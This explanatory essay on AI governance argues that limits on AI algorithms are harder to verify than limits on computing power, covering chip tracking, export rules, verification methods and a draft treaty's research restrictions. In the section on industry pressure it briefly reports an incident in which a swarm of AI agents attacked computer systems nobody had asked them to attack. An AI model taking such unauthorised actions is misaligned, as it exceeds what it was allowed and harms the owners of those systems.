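# Why limits on AI algorithms are harder to verify than limits on computing power

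## Compute, algorithms and what it means to limit each

Governments that wanted to slow or halt the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by agreement could limit computing power or research into better algorithms. Computing power comes mainly from specialised chips in large data centres. Algorithms are the methods that determine how much a developer gets out of a given amount of computing power. Either limit is of little use to a government that cannot tell whether its rivals are complying. The usual reason for thinking that limits on algorithms are harder to verify is that chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and locate, whereas an algorithm is knowledge, which a small group may find with modest equipment and anyone can copy at no cost. A better algorithm also lets fewer chips do the same work, so even an agreement that covers only chips has to take algorithms into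 account.

### Training, running and the FLOP

A current AI model is a network of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. To set the weights, developers train the network on very large amounts of text, images or other data. Each time the output misses its target, a procedure adjusts the weights slightly so that the next attempt comes closer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an early stage, called pre-training, that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and gives the model its general knowledge. In post-training, developers then refine the model for particular uses, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.

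Running a finished model is called inference. Unlike in training, the model's weights stay fixed while the chips compute an answer to a user's question. One answer takes very little computation compared with training. But recent models generate long chains of intermediate steps before they reply, and the extra computation improves their results in mathematics, coding and science. Chips used only for inference can therefore still make an AI system more capable.

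Compute means the computing power used to train or run models. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step on a chip, such as multiplying two numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros), and that the compute used for the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year.

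Such numbers are easier to grasp as chips. The H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 10^15 operations a second when fully busy. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and 40% of the maximum is a reasonable allowance for a training run. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so one H100 supplies

10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP a year.

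A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 80 H100s for a year, or about 950 for a month. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 95,000 H100s for a month.

### Better algorithms and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in training methods, model designs or the use of data that reduces the compute a developer needs for a given capability. Suppose a company spends 3 × 10^24 FLOP on training a model that can pass a professional exam. A year later its engineers find a better way of adjusting the weights, and a new model trained on the same chips passes the exam after 10^24 FLOP, a third as much. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed the earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, including one of doctoral-level science questions, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute.

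A short formula keeps the two inputs apart:

E = A × C

C is physical compute, the number of operations the chips perform. A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year, when A equals 1. E is effective compute, the number of operations a developer would have needed in the base year to get the same result. In the example, A has risen to 3, so a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A law banning runs above 2 × 10^24 FLOP would have stopped the company in the base year but would allow the equally capable successor.

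A usually includes improvements in data. Researchers estimate A by comparing how much compute two models needed to reach the same score, and that comparison alone can't distinguish a better training method from cleaner data.

The formula simplifies in other ways too. It gives A a single value for runs of every size, although some improvements (scale-dependent algorithms) help mainly in very large runs. A multiplier also can't describe a new method that produces a capability the old methods did not produce at all, a possibility Bengio and colleagues also allow for. How a limit's effect changes over time depends most on how fast A grows, and they cite an estimate of a factor of two to six a year.

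### Monitoring, verification and prevention

People discussing how to enforce such limits often confuse three tasks. One is monitoring, which means observing what happens. A ministry does this when it reads the electricity meters of its own data centres, as does a company when it logs what its researchers run.

Verification means convincing a party that has reasons for distrust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines it loosely as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Rival states need a higher standard. Each side needs justified confidence that the other is keeping to the rules, even though the other may have staged what the inspectors see. The evidence must also protect legitimate secrets. A data centre's location or capacity may be strategically sensitive, which the brief discusses as a tradeoff between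 transparency and security.

Prevention makes the forbidden act impossible or difficult, whether or not anyone is watching. Examples include an export ban on chips and a cloud company's refusal to rent a large cluster to an unlicensed customer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that some technologies could be used for both prevention and verification. Verification can also prevent violations, because a government that expects to be caught may decide not to cheat.

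Success at one task does not ensure success at the others. A laboratory can log every keystroke of its staff and still have no way to show a foreign government that the logs are complete. An export ban may keep new chips out of a country but provide no information about the chips already there. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute and algorithms differ sharply on prevention: a supplier can withhold a chip from a user, but data, algorithms and trained models are intangible, and one person's use of them does not reduce what is available to others.

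### Two sample rules

Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10^24 FLOP. An inspector would look for roughly 950 H100s running for a month, or an equivalent combination of chips and time. The inspector could try to trace the chips through the building that houses them, the power they draw or the company that sold them. The inspector would also have to learn what the chips were computing, and a cluster serving a model to customers can look much like one training a model. The treaty would also have to define a single run. Otherwise a developer could divide the work into stages that each stay under the limit, or take a permitted model and use a great deal more compute on post-training. These difficulties are serious, but they all concern a quantity, so governments that disagree about it can at least agree on what they would need to measure.

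A ban on research into better training methods would be harder to verify than a limit on computing power. New source code is weak evidence of a violation because every software company produces it daily, and small test runs can look the same as a student's coursework. If an inspector finds a notebook in which an engineer has changed the schedule for adjusting a model's weights, the change could be a repair, part of a safety experiment, or a discovery that cuts the cost of training to a third. The engineer may not know which until someone tries it on a larger model. The inspector has to judge the change's purpose and significance, and no instrument can measure either. That leaves mostly people and their records, such as interviews, internal messages, informants, and outsiders stationed among the staff. If the engineer has already made the prohibited discovery, they will still remember it after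 the notebook is confiscated.

### Who wants limits, and where diplomacy stands

Neither rule is in force between any two states, but some of the recent pressure for similar rules has come from inside the AI industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that training and technical progress should continue, but more slowly. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. He also cites an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He argues that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, and that even one or two extra years of safety research would greatly reduce the danger. Some politicians go further,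 including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Opponents point to the harm a slowdown would do. Amodei concedes that holding the technology back would deprive people of its benefits, which he says in the essay include cures for most major diseases. Sastry and colleagues favour governing AI through compute, but warn that controls on chips could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. The most politically powerful objection concerns rivals. President Donald Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put its lead over China at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's foreign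 ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) attribute that reaction partly to fear that the United States means to contain China's economy, and think it may change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

Amodei accepts a version of the objection about rivals. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. A government that could confirm a rival's slowdown would not need a lead to cover its own, but Leicht and Singer say the science of verification is still "nascent". Companies have also yet to settle whether a slower pace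 means a ceiling on capabilities or a different division of compute. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's appeal but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He added that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public.

Talks between the United States and China have so far produced little that anyone could check. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about AI, which the White House now calls "super intelligence", and on a channel for communicating about incidents. The dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super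 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. China's official account had one line on AI, covering coordination, security risks and human control, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, had hoped for more. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, reported an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found that no written statement from the talks included it. As of early December 2026, the two governments had discussed guardrails but had published no verified limit on compute or research.

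National policy is changing. On 3 December the White House announced dates by which American companies that had signed its AI accord would hire external auditors and set up internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Those measures concern the safety of models and limit neither computing power nor algorithms. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that American politicians are also weighing a cut-off of China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools. Such a cut-off would be a preventive measure involving no agreement or verification.

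### The argument, step by step

The case that algorithms are the harder input to limit, and that this undermines limits on compute, has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Compute is observable. Large training runs need many specialised chips, which take up space, draw power and come from a few suppliers.
2. Prohibited research is hard to define, because the same work can serve safety, routine engineering or a more capable model.
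3. Discovering a better algorithm needs little that an outsider could see.
4. The available checks on research, such as interviews and access to internal records, give weaker assurance than the checks on chips.
5. Algorithmic progress makes leftover compute more capable. Leftover compute means the chips that remain usable for prohibited development under an agreement, because they are hidden, fall below the reporting limit or sit in consumer devices.
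6. Therefore a limit on compute alone expires.

The conclusion requires only that some chips are left over and that algorithms keep improving. It would hold even if research were perfectly easy to inspect, as long as nobody restricted it. The difficulty of verifying research matters because it is an obstacle to the obvious remedy, which is to restrict research as well.

The evidence is mixed on how much data and compute it takes to discover a better algorithm. Sastry and colleagues note that the Transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, came out of work that used about as much data and compute as researchers already had. But according to Bengio and colleagues, most of AI companies' spending on compute goes to research and development. If much of that spending pays for experiments needed to find better algorithms, a limit on chips also slows the research and stays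 effective for longer than the argument implies.

A limit on computing power expires when a covert project's effective compute reaches the amount that a dangerous capability requires. A covert project is a secret and usually state-backed effort to continue prohibited development. Suppose the capability takes 10^26 FLOP with base-year algorithms, and the project can gather enough leftover chips for 10^24. The limit then holds until A reaches 100. That threshold rises if inspectors find more of the hidden chips, and A gets closer to it with each improvement that the project discovers, steals or reads in a published paper.

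## How a limit on compute can be checked

Sastry and colleagues break the premise that compute is observable into four properties: large-scale compute is detectable, excludable (whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them) and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. They rated algorithms on the same four properties.

| Property | Compute | Algorithms | What this means for an algorithm |
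|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | It may exist only as a few lines of code, or in someone's memory |
| Excludability | High | Low | Its owner can keep it secret, but nobody can recall it after publication |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Tests can measure how much compute it saves, once someone has tried it |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Medium | A few companies employ many leading researchers, but a discovery needs no particular supplier |

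The ratings are judgements from early 2024, and the first depends heavily on size. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon machine with 20,000 H100s, which draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 20,000 American homes. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts. The 950 H100s that could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in a month therefore need about 1.2 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might also use, and 16 H100s in two servers need about 20 kilowatts. Satellite images and electricity records are good evidence for the largest of these systems but nearly useless for the smallest. An owner could also hide a large site underground or inside another industrial complex, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden in this way.

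On excludability there is a precedent: in the 1970s the United States tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

Chips are easy to quantify because inspectors can count them and test their speed. A treaty would still have to specify the numerical precision at which speed is measured, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. An H100, for example, performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

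The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on machines for printing circuit patterns that only the Dutch company ASML builds. An agreement could require counting the chips at TSMC and the machines at ASML. Supply may not stay this concentrated, since a country that fears being cut off has a strong reason to develop its own suppliers.

### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

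How much these properties help an inspector depends on the rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it under present conditions. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

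At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP a second.

They reach 10^22 FLOP in about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days, and 10^24 FLOP in about five years. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve both times.

The limit on cluster size therefore does much more to enforce the upper threshold than the lower one. A single unmonitored cluster would need years to complete a banned run, and its owner would probably rather spend the money on something else. The same cluster can pass the lower threshold in under three weeks, so at that level the draft depends on people obeying the law. The upper threshold is also strict by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that two well-known 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, were trained with four to five times the compute at which the ban begins.

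### Counting chips from the factory onwards

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips in preference to searching for secret data centres. A covert site may be hard to find, and advances in distributed training (spreading one run over several sites) could let many small sites act as one. But every advanced chip has to come out of one of a few factories. Inspectors there would record how many working chips leave the production line, follow each sale and resale, and compare the result with what owners declare:

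unexplained = produced − retired − declared

Take a made-up world with 10 million H100-equivalents, and the same world after production has tripled the total.

| H100-equivalents | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Produced to date | 10,000,000 | 30,000,000 |
| Retired | 500,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Declared by owners | 9,400,000 | 28,200,000 |
| Unexplained | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1% error in the production figure | ±100,000 | ±300,000 |

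Some of the unexplained chips will have failed and been scrapped without paperwork, and others will be in transit or the result of a clerical mistake. If the production figure may be wrong by 1% in either direction, the true number of unexplained chips could at first be anywhere from zero to 200,000, and the inspectors cannot tell whether anyone has cheated. Yet 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Once the stock has tripled, the same 1% corresponds to 300,000 chips, which could complete the run in under ten days.

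Under a ban, the absolute size of the error matters more than its share of the world's chips, because a dangerous capability takes a certain amount of effective compute no matter how many chips sit idle elsewhere. That share has not grown, which would be somewhat reassuring if the only danger were a cheat overtaking developers who were free to use the rest. The best remedy is to account for new chips much more strictly than old ones. If each new chip is tracked by serial number from the factory to a monitored site, most of the error will come from chips sold before the agreement. The number of those that would remain hidden is one of the main unknowns in estimating how long a limit could last.

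Attempts to trace chip sales have had discouraging results. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. At the price Scher and colleagues give, a billion dollars buys about 32,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in less than a day. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. This smuggling took place under export controls that China had never accepted. Both governments would, at least officially, cooperate with a joint registry, but the records of chips already sold would still have gaps.

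To find those older chips, Scher and colleagues would combine compulsory reporting with supply-chain records, electricity data, intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at another party's demand. At declared sites, inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to check that none left. Scher and Thiergart think such inspections could begin almost immediately, because they need access and staff but no new technology.

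A chip might also confirm its location remotely. Several servers at known places send it a message, and the chip signs each reply with a secret key. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives ten milliseconds after the message was sent came from at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A dishonest owner can delay the reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. The method depends on the key staying secret, because another device with the key could answer in the chip's place. MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work warns that the security of present chips is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

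### What the United States already requires

Parts of this system now exist, although the American government introduced them to control exports, not to verify a treaty. In January 2026 it began to consider applications to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. Total exports of a product to China and Macau, measured by processing power, may not exceed half of what American customers have received. The exporter must also describe the buyer's physical security and its checks on customers, and list certain remote users, including any in China, Russia or Iran.

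The exporter must also confirm that a buyer offering cloud services will not pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission. Although a laboratory measures the chips, the government relies mainly on a promise about the weights, backed by any checks it later chooses to make.

There is little evidence yet of how well these conditions work. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the government had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and that Nvidia has since halted its H200 deliveries.

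Chinese companies had meanwhile found it easier to rent chips in other countries, so a second rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers the use of chips after export. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The limit equals about 750 H100s at full power, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and it applies to linked data centres as a group. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s take about 39 days to perform 10^24 FLOP. The American limit is about 47 times the 16-chip threshold in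 MIRI's draft, and it concerns who uses the chips, not what they compute.

The same rule repealed a January 2025 export control on model weights that the government had never enforced. American policy has moved towards controlling computing power, the input that officials can count.

Companies have begun to track location too. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that smaller cloud providers outside the United States must install Fleet Intelligence, software that estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). It covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also plans physical checks, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for non-compliance. The Standard's *Nvidia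 faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, that would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and report suspected diversion. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

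These measures give the US government information about other countries' chips, but they don't give the Chinese government comparable information about America's. A Chinese inspector would also have little reason to trust tracking software from an American company. Still, the measures make it more credible that governments could trace chips, since a manufacturer and a regulator are now trying to do so on a commercial scale.

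### Checking what the chips are doing

An inspector who knows where the chips are still has the harder task of chip-use verification, which means establishing that a data centre full of lawful chips is not training an unlawful model.

One approach is to account for the chips' time. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the operator keeps a log of every job and the inspectors manage to confirm 97% of the hours. The remaining 216,000 hours could supply

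216,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP,

or nearly a third of the amount that MIRI's draft would ban. Four such months would exceed it. A 3% gap would be unremarkable in most audits, but here it is too large, and a real agreement would cover hundreds of sites. Inspectors could tolerate a bigger gap if the threshold were higher, or if they could show that the unconfirmed hours came in fragments too scattered to belong to one run.

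A verifier can confirm an entry in the log by repeating part of the work. During training, the operator saves copies of the model at intervals. The verifier picks two neighbouring copies, starts from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result matches the later one. The operator cannot know in advance which intervals the verifier will choose. Small numerical differences between runs complicate the comparison, and an operator determined to cheat might design code or data to pass the test. The verifier also needs the model, the code and the data, which the operator most wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart therefore call for repeating the work in a mutually trusted data centre, one that all parties believe will not leak what it processes, but they admit that such centres would be difficult to create.

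Other methods avoid reading the code. Training and inference differ in how much power the chips draw over time and in how much data they exchange, so outside measurements might distinguish them. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would be enough if someone deliberately disguised the workload. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. In ordinary training across many machines, the chips must constantly exchange large volumes of corrections to the model's weights, whereas a chatbot sends out only text. Inspectors could leave a group of, say, 128 chips with fast connections among themselves and only a narrow connection to the outside. The group could still run a chatbot for customers but could not efficiently join a larger training run. This would require only minor changes to existing technology and physical access to check that nobody had added a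 cable.

### Six layers and a trusted data centre

No single method is reliable enough on its own today, so most proposals combine several. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier must confirm that declared uses of compute are what the operator claims and comply with the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses in either known or hidden data centres. The paper draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts to describe six largely independent ways of gathering this evidence.

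Three of the six methods use hardware. Security features inside the chips could log what they run. Network taps, which are devices on the cables between chips, could copy the traffic so that a verifier can compare it with the declared work. Sensors could record physical signs such as power use so that the verifier can estimate how much computing took place. The security features give the closest view, but the verifier has to trust whoever designed and made the chip. Some versions of the taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, but this would require installing and guarding a lot of extra equipment.

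The remaining three methods are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies. They rely on people and need little new technology. The American Senate has passed a bill, reported by Mangalorean, that would pay people who expose chip smuggling 10 to 30% of the resulting fines. It is unclear how well such methods would work against a state, because a government can choose loyal staff, keep their number small and threaten those who talk.

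Combining the layers is valuable to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If each of six layers had an even chance of missing a violation, and the chances were independent, all six would miss it about once in 64 cases. But a government with complete control over its staff may defeat whistleblowing, interviews and human spying together. If those three count as one layer, the chance that every layer misses the violation rises to one in 16. These numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured the real ones.

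Baker and colleagues also consider only activity that uses thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100s working for three months perform nearly 10^25 FLOP, about ten times the threshold for the ban in MIRI's draft. The draft therefore needs finer control than the six layers were meant to give. To compensate, it requires almost every cluster to be in a monitored site.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a related plan. States would install dedicated verification hardware in data centres and jointly set up one data centre whose equipment both sides have examined. The hardware would only do verification, which would keep it simple enough for both sides to inspect. The shared centre would run the agreed checks on sensitive material without revealing it. Harack and colleagues designed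 the plan for unfavourable conditions, in which training works well across scattered sites, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty covers.

### Unfinished hardware, secrets and disguised workloads

Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues themselves judge that rules on data-centre computations could not be verified if states adopted them today, but could be after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of development, though they estimated that one kind of secure add-on processor, which would monitor a chip and resist tampering, could be designed and tested in under two years. Two years later, the tools in commercial use mainly establish where chips are. A treaty would depend most on techniques for checking what chips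 compute, but industry and governments have given these much less attention.

Scher and Thiergart reply that access can often replace technology. If a government lets foreign inspectors live beside its data centres, count the chips and examine the connections, much of the missing hardware is unnecessary. They therefore think many agreements could be verified even at short notice. Harack and colleagues are gloomier about the present, largely because they assume that states will insist on protecting their secrets. Both can be right, because they are describing different political situations. Governments might accept intrusive inspections after a frightening accident, but they would almost certainly refuse them in the mood of the 2026 summits.

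These reports also share authors, so they should not be counted as separate confirmations that the technology will arrive. Miles Brundage co-wrote the Sastry, Baker and Harack papers, and Aaron Scher co-wrote MIRI's draft, the 2024 study and the Oxford report. The field is small, and few people outside it have tried to break the proposed systems. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this when they call for pilot programmes and for teams to attack the designs before states rely on them.

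Secrecy is the harder political problem. An inspector who can confirm what a chip is doing may also learn how a company trains its models or what an army uses them for. The proposed remedies limit what the inspector sees. Remote location checks can reveal only a chip's approximate location, and a shared data centre could report whether a test was passed without releasing the code. Each state must still verify that the shared machines contain no hidden channel, even though the hardware may come from its rival's suppliers. Checking one small cluster to that standard is more realistic than checking every data centre in the world.

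Some critics worry more about surveillance of the public than about the loss of state secrets. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* responds to this worry in defending Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China. The essay compares registration and inspection of chip factories and data centres with the American rules for addictive medicines, which burden manufacturers and pharmacies but hardly amount to a police state. It adds that the export conditions of January 2026 introduced customer checks and laboratory tests with almost no public protest. The comparison is persuasive for a rule that covers large data centres. It is weaker for a limit of 16 chips, which would subject universities and small companies to inspection, and weaker still if better algorithms one day made ordinary computers useful for dangerous training. The essay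 accepts that production of consumer devices might then need a tax or a redesign.

The remaining difficulty is telling permitted work from prohibited work, which better equipment may never fully solve. Inspectors recognise training by features it has today, such as heavy traffic between chips, and researchers are working to change those features for ordinary commercial reasons. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful training run over scattered sites has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models, so limits on connections would still be a serious obstacle today. A method that needed much less communication would weaken those limits, even if no one had hidden any chips. Progress in algorithms can therefore undermine the checks on compute as well as the limit itself. Scher and colleagues respond by extending their research ban to work that would endanger verification,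 so their limit on chips already depends on a limit on research.

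## Deciding which research is prohibited

The parties to a ban on large training runs can agree once, in advance, on how to count operations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is a forerunner of MIRI's draft and would have inspectors use either the 16-bit equivalent of the operations or the raw total, whichever is higher. Under a research ban, someone has to judge each new idea as it appears, based on its purpose and what it will lead to.

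### What Article VIII covers

Restricted research usually means research that an agreement prohibits because it would advance AI capabilities or weaken verification. In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover both controlled and prohibited research. Controlled research may continue, but governments must monitor it and open it to review. Prohibited research must stop, and governments may not fund, host, teach or publish it. A research controls division, with a representative from each member state, would decide which research belongs in each class and could change the boundary later.

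Article VIII of the draft restricts improvements in training general-purpose AI that would "significantly" raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computing resources needed. It also restricts methods designed to evade the compute thresholds, and ways of training across scattered sites that would let a developer work outside monitored data centres. Advances in AI chip manufacturing and design are restricted too, partly because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, remains allowed unless it advances general cognitive abilities.

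The earlier draft had no such qualifiers. It restricted any improvement to the methods behind leading models that would raise their capabilities or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also restricted all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. That wording is easier to apply, because an inspector only has to find some gain, but it would also restrict much of the routine engineering at any company that runs AI models. The later wording leaves far more work unrestricted, but someone has to decide how large a gain must be to count as significant.

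Small gains are a particular problem because a division that judged each paper by itself might approve them all, even if their combined effect was large. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. But 19 separate improvements in a year, each raising efficiency by 6%, would together raise it by a factor of about 3 (1.06^19 ≈ 3), which is about the yearly gain that Scher and colleagues take from historical trends.

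*The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on MIRI's draft, describes the research to restrict in similar terms, as work that raises general-purpose capabilities or advances distributed training. Neither document gives the detailed rules an inspector would need.

### Five borderline projects

A university group might find a faster way to compute attention, the step in which a language model compares each word of its input with the others, and state in its paper that the aim is to save electricity. Article VIII concerns effects, so the motive would make no difference. An inspector could rerun the code and confirm that it halves the computation the step needs. If attention takes a fifth of the computation in an ordinary training run, the saving is a modest 10%. In a run on very long documents, attention might take four-fifths, and the saving would be 40%. The inspector cannot know which kind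 of run later developers will choose. It is also unclear whether a method useful only for running finished models would be legal, since the article refers to training methods while its commentary adds inference.

A technique that makes a model safer can also make it more dangerous by making it more capable. Suppose researchers train a model to check each step of its reasoning so that it misleads users less often, and its mathematics scores rise as well. Inspectors could measure both effects and read the original research proposal, but they could not separate the two effects or determine by measurement whether the gain in safety justified the gain in capability. Article VIII exempts narrow applications but not safety research, although the treaty's main purpose is to give such research time. The division would probably have to classify the work as controlled and keep monitoring it.

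Improving a data filter, which removes poor documents before training, may not look like AI research. Companies already filter out illegal material, and the same program could remove both abusive images and badly written web pages. Inspectors could list the documents a filter rejects, then train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and compare them. But the difference might not persist in a much larger model, and a filter built to select medical texts could later be used to select mathematics problems. The earlier draft names data curation among the methods it covers, whereas Article VIII does not mention data. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) accepts that improvements in data may be difficult to define and suggests simpler substitutes, such as a limit on the share of training data that is AI-generated.

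A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for a chip. Suppose an improved compiler lets an H100 reach 46% of its maximum speed during training instead of 40%. A training run still uses the same number of operations, so it comes no closer to the FLOP limit, but 16 unmonitored H100s would now reach 10^24 FLOP in 4.3 years instead of about five. An inspector could measure the gain exactly by timing the chips. But the compiler also speeds up weather forecasts and engineering simulations, and the inspector could not tell from examining it which use its makers had in mind. Article VIII mentions chip design but not compilers. Whether it covers this one depends on whether the division measures computing resources in operations or in chip-hours.

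The last project is a theorem about how quickly a certain kind of search approaches its best answer, published with no mention of AI. Inspectors could check the proof and the author's funding and correspondence, but they could not rule out that an engineer would use the theorem two years later to design a better training method. Since Article VIII applies to research in machine learning and other approaches to AI, the theorem would probably be legal until someone applied it to AI, which might take ten lines of code. Banning theorems on suspicion would put a large part of mathematics under review.

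An inspector can often measure the gain from a method at a scale someone has already tested. But prohibitions under the treaty depend on what the method would do for systems approaching superintelligence, and the surest way to find out is to try it in a larger training run, which the treaty exists to prevent. Scher calls the downstream effects of research inherently difficult to predict, and he deliberately leaves open which research to prohibit. American and Chinese experts could run the same tests on the same filter in good faith and reach different conclusions, and a government that wanted to cheat could exploit that uncertainty.

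### Banned topics, approved methods and test results

A treaty could reduce the number of these judgements by using a different kind of rule. The most familiar kind is a list of banned topics, which works well when each topic can be identified by something physical, such as an organism or a chemical. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines that ruled out certain experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms, and a laboratory could tell from the organism whether it was complying. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sorts chemicals into three lists according to their peaceful uses, and inspectors can test for each chemical because its composition is fixed.

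A list of banned research topics can't name a training method that nobody has invented yet, and the method's inventor can describe it as data cleaning or routine maintenance. Officials may respond by making the topics broader, but a broader list can forbid a great deal of harmless work and still miss the next important discovery. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) found that American lists of critical technologies included almost every modern innovation, and they cite a government audit that judged such lists too broad to guide protection.

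MIRI's draft would use a list of approved methods for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would treat any method not on the list as evidence that someone had done restricted research. They would only have to recognise that a method is new, rather than predict where it leads. Scher adds that a covert project might make a discovery on hidden chips and then want to exploit it on the much larger monitored clusters. A review of the training code there could catch the project.

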